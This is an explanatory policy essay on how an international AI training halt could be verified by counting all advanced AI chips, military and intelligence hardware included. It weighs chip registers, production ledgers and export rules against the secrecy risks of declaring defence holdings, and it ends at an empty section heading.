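# Counting all advanced AI chips, whoever owns them, to bring government and military AI under a training halt

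## Training halts, AI chips and the problem of military clusters

A training halt is an agreement between states to stop training AI models above a stated limit, for a fixed period or until certain conditions are met. Public discussion of a halt mostly concerns companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable models on the market. Armed forces and intelligence services can use the same hardware, though, and a halt that stopped the companies but not a defence ministry would mainly shift training from companies to the military. One proposal is to declare and track every advanced AI chip in a country, whoever owns it. This would include military hardware in the count without requiring inspectors to learn what it is doing. Some critics would leave defence hardware out altogether, and others think a count proves too little unless inspectors can also check what the chips are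 running.

No intergovernmental halt was in force at the start of December 2026, and that year's pauses were companies' own decisions. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes the latest, Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. In September, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for serious incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* lists model testing and human oversight among the dialogue's subjects. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written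 statement from the talks includes this. The published accounts mention neither a limit on training nor a count of chips.

### Training runs and the compute threshold

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. Developers produce such a model in a training run, a long computation in which software feeds the model enormous amounts of data and adjusts billions of its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and a training halt would normally leave it legal.

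Large AI models are trained and run on AI chips, which are processors built for these calculations, such as Nvidia's H100. Training needs a great many chips linked together. According to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*, the chips divide up the calculations within each training step and work in parallel, but the steps come one after another, and every chip has to share its results with every other chip before the next step can begin. Tens of thousands of chips must therefore communicate as one system. Unconnected chips in a warehouse can't train a frontier model, but they could be used to build a cluster that can.

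In an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate data centre in Texas. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that distributed training could let a large run be split across multiple sites, with clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each. They expect a state that wanted to cheat to try this.

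The size of a run is measurable in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The total for a run is roughly

*number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time × share of peak speed achieved.*

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a developer runs 100,000 of them for 150 days, or about 1.3 × 10⁷ seconds, at 40% of their peak speed, the run takes about 5 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). With 10,000 chips, the same run would take 1,500 days, a little over four years. FLOP measures total work, while FLOP/s measures speed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that an agreement could set its limit in either one. A slow cluster could eventually exceed a limit on total work, whereas a limit on speed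 can be applied to a cluster before it has trained anything.

Chips also differ in speed, so a bare count can mislead. Analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing speed. A state with 1,000 chips two and a half times as fast as an H100 and 2,000 older chips half as fast as an H100 has 3,000 chips and 3,500 H100-equivalents. The research group Epoch AI put world capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Those chips draw over 10 gigawatts, the article reports. The unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect how well a cluster can train.

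A compute threshold is the amount of calculation, in FLOP, above which an agreement bans a training run or subjects it to monitoring. With a numerical threshold, rival governments can argue about chips, hours and speed, which inspectors have some hope of measuring, instead of having to settle what "dangerous" or "frontier" training means each time a case comes up. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds physical reasons for basing rules on hardware: large clusters are hard to overlook, nobody can copy a chip the way they copy data or an algorithm, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

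An inspector can use the same arithmetic to work backwards from hardware to possible violations. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that records what its chips have done, has outsiders verify the record, and then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to complete a banned training run. That argument holds for a single building, but extending it to a country requires knowing how many chips the country has.

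Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that training compute is a proxy for danger, chosen because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, in which case the threshold would have to fall too. Proposals already differ on where to set it.

### Why state programs are the hard case

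Holliday and Fithian, who co-wrote a plan for a ten-year halt, told Nautilus that they consider only a case in which the United States and China both want to stop. Even then, each government's willingness depends on being able to verify that the other has stopped. A US official who suspects that the People's Liberation Army is training in secret has a reason to keep a secret American program alive, and a Chinese official who expects this has the same reason to keep a Chinese one, even if neither has seen any cheating. Proposing restraint can also draw suspicion. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump said of China in September, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot."

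Companies are easier to monitor than militaries, partly because of their accounting and tax records. Fithian points out that AI chips are expensive capital goods and that firms record them when they buy them, sell them and write them off against tax. An American business that hid its chips from the tax authorities would lose large tax savings. A defence ministry has no such incentive to report its chips, and it can buy them through a classified budget. The manufacturer may still have records of the sale, but much of the buyer's paper trail would be missing.

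Better monitoring of known data centres does not fill that gap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that its proposed checks work only on monitored chips and so cannot rule out research and training in secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. This principle applies regardless of ownership, so it covers a cluster able to exceed the threshold whether it belongs to a cloud company or an air force.

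Armed forces have reasons unrelated to banned training to hold AI chips during a halt and to keep them secret. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions, which can be done with existing models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that even basic facts about a computing site, such as its location or capacity, can reveal other strategic information. A military that is complying with the halt may therefore refuse inspections just as firmly as one that is cheating, so the other side can learn very little from a refusal.

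### What makes a chip military

From here on, "defence cluster" means a group of linked AI chips owned by, operated for or reserved for armed forces or intelligence services. A rule written for one of these three arrangements can easily fail to cover the others.

Defence ministries own some hardware outright. The US Defense Department buys supercomputers for its laboratories through its High Performance Computing Modernization Program and houses them at its own centres. The evidence on China comes largely from purchasing records. In January 2024 Reuters reported, based on tender documents, that Chinese military bodies had bought Nvidia chips that the US had barred from export to China. The batches were small, and tenders cover only the purchases that buyers chose to advertise.

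Contractors run other machines for governments. El Capitan, a supercomputer that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California dedicated in January 2025, has more than 40,000 AMD processors suited to both AI and physics, and is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy owns it, and a private company runs the laboratory under contract. An inventory of Defense Department chips would therefore omit one of the machines most closely tied to the American nuclear arsenal. In April 2021, the US Commerce Department put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations, four of them national supercomputing centres, on its export blacklist, saying they had helped build supercomputers for military users. This accusation comes from a rival government, predates the current generation of AI hardware, and does not establish how much of any centre's time goes to the military.

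Some commercial cloud capacity is also set aside for government work, with a company owning the chips and the state as its customer. Amazon announced in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions (a region is a separate group of data centres). At the ratio of chips to power in Epoch AI's world estimate, 1.3 gigawatts would power nearly two million H100-equivalents. This estimate is rough, the capacity is only planned, and civilian agencies will use part of it. Still, it suggests that Amazon may end up owning the largest pool of hardware open to American defence and intelligence users. The public evidence for a Chinese counterpart is mostly allegation. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo in which US officials accused Alibaba,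 which runs one of China's largest clouds, of helping the Chinese military against American targets. Alibaba denied it.

Neither government publishes a total for the AI chips that its armed forces and intelligence services own or have access to. Outsiders also do not know how classified cloud regions divide their chips between training and inference, or how quickly a ministry could take over commercial clusters in an emergency. Public data sets are of limited help because they track companies. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. The rest are a mix of chips in China, chips owned by smaller firms and chips whose owners have not been identified. Even when the owner is known, someone else may be using the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the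 chips they train on.

A chip's user may be in a different country from the chip. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules on remote access to American chips, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries must now identify their end users. Megaspeed of Singapore, one firm under investigation, sells Chinese companies computing power from chips in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. A count by territory would assign the chips in Malaysia to Malaysia, and it would not list an army that rented capacity through a front company as a holder.

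### Correct and complete declarations

Any system that begins with states declaring their chips has to check whether the declarations are true (correctness) and whether they leave anything out (completeness). The terms come from nuclear safeguards, where completeness became much more important after 1991, when inspectors learned that Iraq had secretly pursued uranium enrichment while its declared sites were under inspection.

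Suppose a state declares 60,000 H100s at three data centres, and inspectors count the chips and find all 60,000. The declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if the army keeps another 20,000 in a fourth building that the state didn't mention. Inspectors could recount the chips at the first three sites every week without finding out. A declaration can also be complete but incorrect. The state might list all four buildings and all 80,000 chips but describe the army's 20,000 as an older, slower model. A technician with access to the racks could discover this in an afternoon.

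Inspectors can check whether a state's declaration is correct at the sites it shows them, but to check whether it is complete they need evidence from elsewhere, such as chipmakers' sales records, satellite images or an informant. An exemption for defence hardware makes that evidence much harder to use. If the agreement covers only civilian chips, a state can leave a military data centre off its list without breaking any rule. A rival that discovers the site cannot tell from the declaration whether it has found a permitted military computer or the start of a banned training run.

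## The case for counting every chip, whoever owns it

The companies that make AI chips may be the best source of evidence about what a state has left off its declaration. A defence ministry can omit a building from a list, but it will struggle to acquire tens of thousands of advanced chips without a factory making them and a firm selling them. Supporters of a universal count would use these companies' records for chip stock accounting, which treats government and private chips the same way. Inspectors would log each chip at the factory, track it through sales and transfers until it is destroyed, and compare the total with what each state has declared.

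Baker (2023) described an early version of this scheme in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker labelled it "not a policy suggestion" and wanted to show that methods with a track record in nuclear arms control could verify a country's account of its chips. States would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip to an international body, and would do the same for the machines that make such chips. Chips built for data centres would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction plants, or in transit between them. Inspectors who found a few thousand of them in an undeclared hangar could therefore establish a violation without working out what the chips were being used for.

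Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) went much further and wrote a full draft treaty with a commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to stop anyone building superintelligence until developers can do it safely. Their draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run worked out earlier. The United States and China would lead a coalition of member states, and a technical body would keep the records. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist today.

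### Deciding what to count

Scher and colleagues define AI chips as specialised circuits designed mainly for AI calculations, and they include hardware built for other purposes that an owner could effectively repurpose. They concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and leave the exact wording to an annex. They rely mainly on their definition of a covered cluster, which is any set of AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would qualify, and so would every supercomputer, which means El Capitan would go on the register even though it is used for nuclear-weapons work.

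The paper sets the line at 16 H100s partly because of the training limit. Sixteen H100s working at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster and less precise than 16-bit, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cluster below the line is too slow to be much use to a cheat on its own. Sixteen H100s also cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. A lower line would be harder to enforce. By the paper's estimate, sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, sites with 1,000 may or may not be, and sites with fewer than 100 would be difficult to find.

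The draft therefore does not count every chip. A company with two eight-chip servers owns exactly 16 H100s and has nothing to register. A thousand such companies would have 16,000 unregistered chips, and anyone trying to account for all of a country's chips would have to estimate that number. Under the draft, states need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of these chips, on the expectation that few will remain once the clusters are registered.

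### Declarations, transfers and destruction

The accounts start with a baseline declaration, the first full statement of what a state holds. Under Article V of the draft, each state has 120 days after the agreement enters into force to find its covered clusters, list them, and bring them into facilities it has declared to the technical body. The register gives the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where these exist, and the equipment linking them. States update it at least every 90 days. Private owners keep their chips. A large data centre can stay where it is and accept inspectors, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

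The 120-day deadline looks optimistic beside the timetable in the paper's own appendix. Authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding clusters of 16 to 100 could take two years. These smaller clusters matter less because the paper expects a few very large facilities to contain the vast majority of chips. It does warn that a gradual approach would give states more opportunities to hide hardware. It also calls for intelligence agencies to start estimating each other's holdings before the agreement takes effect, which would make it easier to notice if chips disappeared at the last minute.

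After the baseline is set, the register has to be updated as chips move. A state must give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, the technical body must approve it first, and inspectors may watch. These rules cover domestic transfers as well as exports, which is important for tracking military holdings. If a cloud company shipped 5,000 chips to a naval research centre in the same country, the state would have to report it just as it would a shipment to Brazil. A lease that left the chips in the company's racks might not count as a transfer, but the chips would still be on the register.

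Chips leave the accounts only when officials certify their destruction. Until then, the draft treats broken and surplus chips as working ones and forbids salvaging or reselling their parts without permission. Otherwise a state could write off 10,000 chips as burnt out, repair them and install them somewhere else. Baker suggests that inspectors attend the destruction and leave cameras running at the plant. States could also be made to store old chips until they are obsolete before scrapping them, according to Baker's appendix.

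### The production ledger

A register compiled by owners is reliable only if the owners are honest. The production ledger is a separate record of chips made and delivered, drawn from chip factories, packaging plants and memory suppliers. It is practical because so few firms are involved. TSMC's dominance of chip manufacturing is the best-known bottleneck, but Scher and colleagues find similar ones all along the supply chain. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips, and most of these are made with TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably runs at only two or three plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Inspectors could also use the presence of this memory to tell AI chips from the phone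 chips that some of the same factories make.

Records from several stages of production can be checked against each other. Suppose an AI chip needs one processor and six stacks of memory. A factory reports making 100,000 processors, and the memory supplier reports 600,000 stacks. If the packaging plant reports only 90,000 finished chips, it has to account for the parts for the other 10,000. Defects might explain the difference, or someone might have sent the parts elsewhere. A state that wanted to falsify the total would need matching false records from companies that may well be in different countries.

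Article VI of the draft would require this kind of monitoring from fabrication to installation. If inspectors cannot track a plant's output, the plant must stop making AI chips until they can. Chip sales between member states would be approved by default, and sales to anyone else would be refused by default. The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment, which members could sell to each other only with the unanimous consent of the coalition's governing council. The stated reason is that a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can keep making chips for many years after its owner's government leaves the agreement. The council could also cap annual production to prevent any state from stockpiling enough chips to resume banned training quickly.

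Baker describes how a state could try to cheat at the factory stage. Managers could under-report what their declared machines produce, so inspectors would put instruments on the machines, monitor purchases of materials and check what leaves the factory. The state could install undeclared machines in a known factory, which inspectors would look for on site. It could also build a secret factory, which would have to be detected through satellites, suppliers' sales records and inspections of suspicious sites. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against a serious attempt to collect and use many chips at undeclared locations, and tentatively calls the whole system highly reliable. That judgment depends on the success of similar methods in nuclear arms control, and nobody has tried them on chips.

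Existing chips are harder to count because no inspector was at the factory when they were made. Scher and colleagues would reconstruct their history from the last few years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the records instead of reading all of them. Scher and colleagues argue that even classified government programmes probably bought their chips through a traceable channel at some point. The military part of the case depends heavily on this claim, which is plausible for chips that an American agency bought from Nvidia but much less plausible for chips that an army got from smugglers.

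Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to jointly control the supply of new chips and trace old ones through customer records. The group estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Nobody has carried out such a search, and the gaps in the records could be larger than the group expects.

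The ledger is also less independent when a state controls its own chip factories. Huawei designs AI chips in China and SMIC manufactures them there, so American officials would have little reason to trust those companies' figures without inspectors at the plants. Chinese officials could say the same of Nvidia. To accommodate this distrust, the draft treaty would have the two governments verify compliance separately as well as through the technical body. The problem should also shrink over time if AI chips last only a few years, because chips made under monitoring will gradually replace those with a doubtful history, although a few tens of thousands of old ones could still matter.

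### Putting a ceiling on military holdings

With a ledger and a register in hand, inspectors can draw up a balance for each state:

*expected stock = chips delivered − chips exported − chips verifiably destroyed*

*residual = expected stock − chips counted or declared*

"Delivered" covers every chip that has reached the state by an agreed date, whether from its own factories or from abroad. The invented figures below show how the balance puts a limit on military holdings.

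| Step | Chips |
|---|---|
| Delivered to the state | 1,000,000 |
| Exported | −50,000 |
| Verifiably destroyed | −30,000 |
| **Expected stock** | **920,000** |
| Counted by inspectors at civilian sites | −860,000 |
| **Most that defence and hidden sites can hold** | **60,000** |
| Declared by the defence ministry as one figure | −55,000 |
| **Residual** | **5,000** |

Inspectors can calculate the ceiling of 60,000 chips before the ministry tells them anything. They use figures from factories, ports, destruction plants and civilian data centres, so they do not need to enter military bases or know where they are. Defence clusters, hidden clusters and loose chips in sets too small to register can total no more than 60,000. If the armed forces have 50,000 chips, at most 10,000 can be in hidden clusters or loose sets.

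The ministry's own figure adds less than it appears to. The 5,000 unexplained chips could be loose chips in university offices, clerical errors, shipments in transit on the day of the count, or a hidden cluster. Even if every chip were accounted for, the army could still have a hidden cluster. Suppose it has 40,000 chips on its bases and another 20,000 in a tunnel. The ministry could declare 60,000, and the books would balance without revealing the tunnel. If the other entries are right, though, the count does rule out an army with 60,000 chips on its bases and 100,000 more in tunnels.

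If those entries are wrong, the ceiling is wrong too. If smugglers had brought in 40,000 chips that the ledger missed, the true stock would be 960,000 and the real ceiling 100,000, but inspectors would still believe the ceiling was 60,000. A 4% error in deliveries would make their figure 40% too low, because the ceiling is a small difference between two large numbers. False destruction certificates or decoys in the racks of a civilian data centre would have the same effect. Mistakes can also make an honest state look guilty. If its customs service failed to record 15,000 exports, the residual would rise from 5,000 to 20,000 even though nobody had hidden a chip.

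Because chips differ in speed, inspectors would need a separate balance for each chip model. With only a combined balance, a cautious rival would have to assume that the armed forces had kept the fastest chips.

Scher and colleagues do not let the ministry report only a single national figure. Their register requires the location of every covered cluster, including military ones. At sites that are sensitive for national security, their draft does let the technical body use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. They do not think a count is enough, and would also have inspectors continuously verify what the chips are doing. They have good reason to want more than a ceiling, because by their own figures 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach the draft's training limit in a little over a day.

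Inspectors would not have to handle all 860,000 civilian chips to do the sum. They could pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask operators to produce those chips. If *N* is the number of chips on the register and *M* is the number missing, the sample needed to find at least one missing chip with probability *p* is roughly

*sample size = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N).*

Baker uses a version of this formula to estimate costs. In the example, if the state had secretly removed 10,000 of its 860,000 registered civilian chips, a random sample of about 200 would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If it had removed only 1,000, inspectors would need to check about 2,000 for the same chance.

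The same method gives 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year for a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, a number Baker deliberately set far above actual production. The estimate assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. For comparison, Baker estimates that nuclear inspectors examine around 140,000 inventory items a year. These calculations are rough and assume that an operator cannot choose which chips the inspectors ask for or borrow replacements from another site in time. They suggest that the expense of counting civilian chips is unlikely to make the idea impractical.

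### Why ownership is left out

A rule that exempts defence hardware has to define it, and contractor-run laboratories and reserved cloud regions make that hard. "Military AI" would be even harder to define, since an army may use the same model to plan deliveries of spare parts and to choose targets. Article V avoids these arguments by covering every cluster above the size limit within a state's jurisdiction. Negotiators would still have to define a chip and a cluster, but unlike military status, these can be defined by speed, memory and network links, which an engineer can measure.

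A defence exemption would also reward states for relabelling civilian chips as military. Suppose the state in the example moved 200,000 chips from its civilian data centres to a company that works only for the army. The civilian count would fall to 660,000, and the gap between that and the expected stock would grow to 260,000. Under a universal count, the ministry would have to raise its declaration by 200,000 or leave the chips unexplained. With the exemption, the state could reply that the chips were now military, and no outsider would be entitled to ask for further details. Companies might also welcome the change if military status spared them inspections.

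States have put military hardware into treaty inventories before. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties listed their capital ships and the tonnage of each. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their declared strategic arms in a classified agreement. These cases show that rival powers will sometimes disclose military holdings to limit them, but they are weaker evidence that governments would disclose chips. A battleship or a missile silo is far easier to spot than a room full of servers, so those inventories probably revealed less new information to the other side than a chip inventory would.

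Supporters of the universal rule recognise that it has a political drawback. Scher and colleagues note that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, some of which exceed the size limit while doing work unrelated to AI. They suggest lighter checks at such sites to make the agreement easier to accept, but warn that treating sites differently could damage the agreement if members came to see this as unfair.

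### Civilian chips that a government could take

Even a perfect inventory of today's defence clusters would understate what a state could use for military training, because a government can take over private hardware. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how large a US project could be if the federal government started it, pooled the private sector's computing power, and spent a share of national income similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. At Apollo's share, spending would be about $244 billion a year.

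They extrapolated Nvidia's revenue and the American share of world computing power, and estimated about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. That would be enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, around 500 times the largest run when they wrote. They calculated that the chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and thought a determined government could supply it. They suggested that Washington could invoke the Defense Production Act to give power equipment priority and to requisition electricity from nearby plants.

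Berg and Ho neither predicted nor recommended such a project. They assumed ample money and political support, and they acknowledged that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. Their discussion of requisition concerns electricity, so it leaves open whether the same law would let a president seize chips from a private data centre. More relevantly for a training halt, Berg and Ho say in a note that pooling the country's computing resources under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power as it would otherwise have. A government could do that without building new factories or power stations.

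The possibility of requisition is a reason to count civilian and military chips together. If a ministry took over a commercial cluster, a defence-only inventory would immediately be out of date, and a civilian-only inventory would shrink without showing where the chips had gone. The total in a single national inventory would stay the same. If the state in the example secretly seized 300,000 chips and moved them to its bases, inspectors would find them missing from civilian sites at the next count, while the production ledger would still show 920,000 in the country.

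Counting does not prevent a seizure, however, and a government that sends troops to a data centre presumably no longer cares about its declarations. The 60,000 ceiling limits how many chips the armed forces could use in secret while the agreement holds. Once the government has openly broken the agreement, the number that matters is the expected stock of 920,000, which it could then use. Rivals would want to know both numbers in advance. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to gather chips into fewer, declared facilities, which other states could more easily watch and, if necessary, disable.

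### What current law tracks

American law already has some parts of this system, but they apply to exports. The most ambitious is the remote-access rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with existing limits on chip shipments. It took effect on 19 November, three days after BIS filed it for public inspection (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

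Under the main control described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip speed in American export law, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. Suppliers should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks the ownership of its customers. If the data centre later starts to serve restricted companies above the limit, it needs authorisation even for chips it has already installed. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and tightens the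 controls on chip factories and packaging firms.

Several of these provisions would be useful in a production ledger, especially the factory checks and the duty to track a chip after its sale. Their legal basis is weaker than the rule's wording suggests. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was outside its export regulations, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals.

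The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and to tell the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The bill is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill included the measure by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), but the White House had not endorsed it. Congress was still considering it on 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of an advocacy group who saw as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

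*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the House committee's text, which applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers "to or within a foreign country". Physical audits are one of several security mechanisms the Commerce Department could choose. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require random or short-notice ones, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrived. Nvidia has begun to act without waiting for Congress, and The Standard reports that it will require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology.

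Malaysia's plan is closer to a national declaration. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The government could then compare the two, though only for the sites the requirement covers.

None of these measures would reveal to a foreign government how many chips the American armed forces have. If the Pentagon bought 50,000 chips from Nvidia and installed them at a base in Virginia, the purchase would involve neither a foreign data centre nor an export from the United States. Neither the remote-access rule nor the Chip Security Act, in the form that the House committee passed, would require anyone to report it.

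## The case for keeping defence hardware out of the count

A defence ministry that intends to honour a training halt still has good reason to keep its chips out of the count. If it declared them, a rival's intelligence service would search the declaration for targets and weaknesses as well as violations. An exemption would avoid that risk. Inspectors would count only civilian chips, and states would have to monitor each other's armed forces with satellites and spies, as they do now.

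### What a rival could learn from each entry

In the previous section's invented state, the ministry declared 55,000 chips. If rivals had believed the state held 150,000, the national total would expose a weakness. British officials had the same worry about inspections between the world wars. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a 1932 Admiralty paper warning that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", a risk Britain could accept only while other countries did not know. Ministers also feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. A low chip count could likewise alarm an ally and encourage an enemy.

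A site's location is more directly useful to an attacker, who needs to know where to aim a missile or send a saboteur. If the declaration also gives the size of each site, the attacker can rank the sites by size. Suppose 45,000 of the 55,000 chips are in one building. A rival would then know that a single strike, or a long power cut, could disable about four-fifths of the ministry's AI hardware.

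Declaring chip models would reveal where a defence ministry gets its supplies. If China's ministry listed Nvidia chips barred from export to China, it would be admitting to evading American controls, and US investigators could use the model and quantity to look for the dealer. If it listed only Huawei chips, American analysts could judge how well Chinese factories were meeting the army's needs. Hackers could also look up known flaws in the software for any model listed.

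Year-to-year growth in the count of defence chips can point to a new programme, and a flat count can point to a shortage of money or chips. The CIA made a similar argument about its budget. It published the total for US intelligence spending in 1997 and 1998 but refused to release the 1999 figure. Its director, George Tenet, argued in court that further figures could help foreign governments follow changes in American intelligence, and the judge sided with the agency. Congress later required an annual total, which the government has published since 2007, suggesting that a single yearly figure was tolerable. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require much more than a yearly total, and its 90-day updates and advance notice of transfers might let a rival see a military build-up as it happened.

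Even an entry as dull as a serial number can be useful for intelligence. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate production. They calculated that Germany built 327 tanks in August 1942, while conventional intelligence had suggested 1,550. German records later showed 342.

With chips, the greater danger is sabotage. A manufacturer's records can link a serial number to a production batch, a delivery route and a customer. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers, added surveillance implants and sent it on. To do this, a spy has to know which box is going to which customer. Someone with a list of military serial numbers could recognise an army's chips when they came back to a repair depot, or work out which distributor would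 handle its next order.

### Putting the entries together

A rival can combine entries that would reveal little on their own. Suppose it has found three of the ministry's data centres by satellite and estimates that they hold 47,000 chips. Once the ministry declares 55,000, the rival can infer that about 8,000 are somewhere it hasn't looked. Planning applications for new power lines and job advertisements for data-centre technicians might then narrow the search. A state could use this kind of subtraction to choose targets as easily as inspectors could use it to look for cheating.

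A declaration would also let a rival check its own intelligence. If one of its informants had reported 54,000 military chips and another 90,000, the rival would learn from an accurate declaration which informant to believe, perhaps on other subjects too. If the list of sites included a data centre that its satellite analysts had missed, they could re-examine the old images to work out why, then look for similar sites elsewhere. Coe and Vaynman warn that even voluntary reports can lead to unintended inferences about what a state has not disclosed. Verification makes this problem worse, because a rival can only test its sources against a figure it trusts.

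### Who may release the figures

No single American office could easily hand over a complete list of the government's AI chips. Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, gave the power to classify information to the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they designate. The information they could classify included military plans, intelligence activities and the vulnerabilities of installations. In general, the official who classified a fact, or that person's successor or superior, could declassify it. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy would therefore each have a say in whether to disclose their own chips. The order also allowed officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts, such as a table of military data centres that newspapers had already reported individually, if the combination revealed something new and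 sensitive.

The history of America's nuclear warhead count suggests that a total for military chips would be easier to release than a list. The Defense and Energy departments must both agree to declassify the warhead count. The Obama administration published a figure of 5,113 warheads in 2010, the Trump administration declined to release an update in 2019, and the Biden administration resumed publication in 2021. A president could probably declare a military chip total, either publicly or in confidence to a foreign government, but the next president might stop doing so.

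China's rules allow even less routine disclosure. Its Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, treats defence and the activities of the armed forces as possible state secrets, and lets the Central Military Commission define military secrets. It also requires officials to protect data that become secret when combined. The commission's detailed rules are not public, so outsiders cannot check how they apply to AI chips. Beijing has never published its number of nuclear warheads, and a count of the army's chips would very probably be secret too. Releasing it would presumably need approval from the commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

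Another reason to keep a chip total secret is that it can reveal hidden spending. At the mid-2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 55,000 of them would cost around $1.7 billion. If the ministry's published budget contained only $1 billion for computing, a rival could conclude that the other $700 million had come from a secret budget or another agency. A cloud company with a classified contract generally needs its customer's permission to discuss the work, so it couldn't freely report the chips it had reserved for an intelligence agency. If it left them out but published its overall total, analysts could estimate the size of the contract from the difference.

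### When verification makes a state less safe

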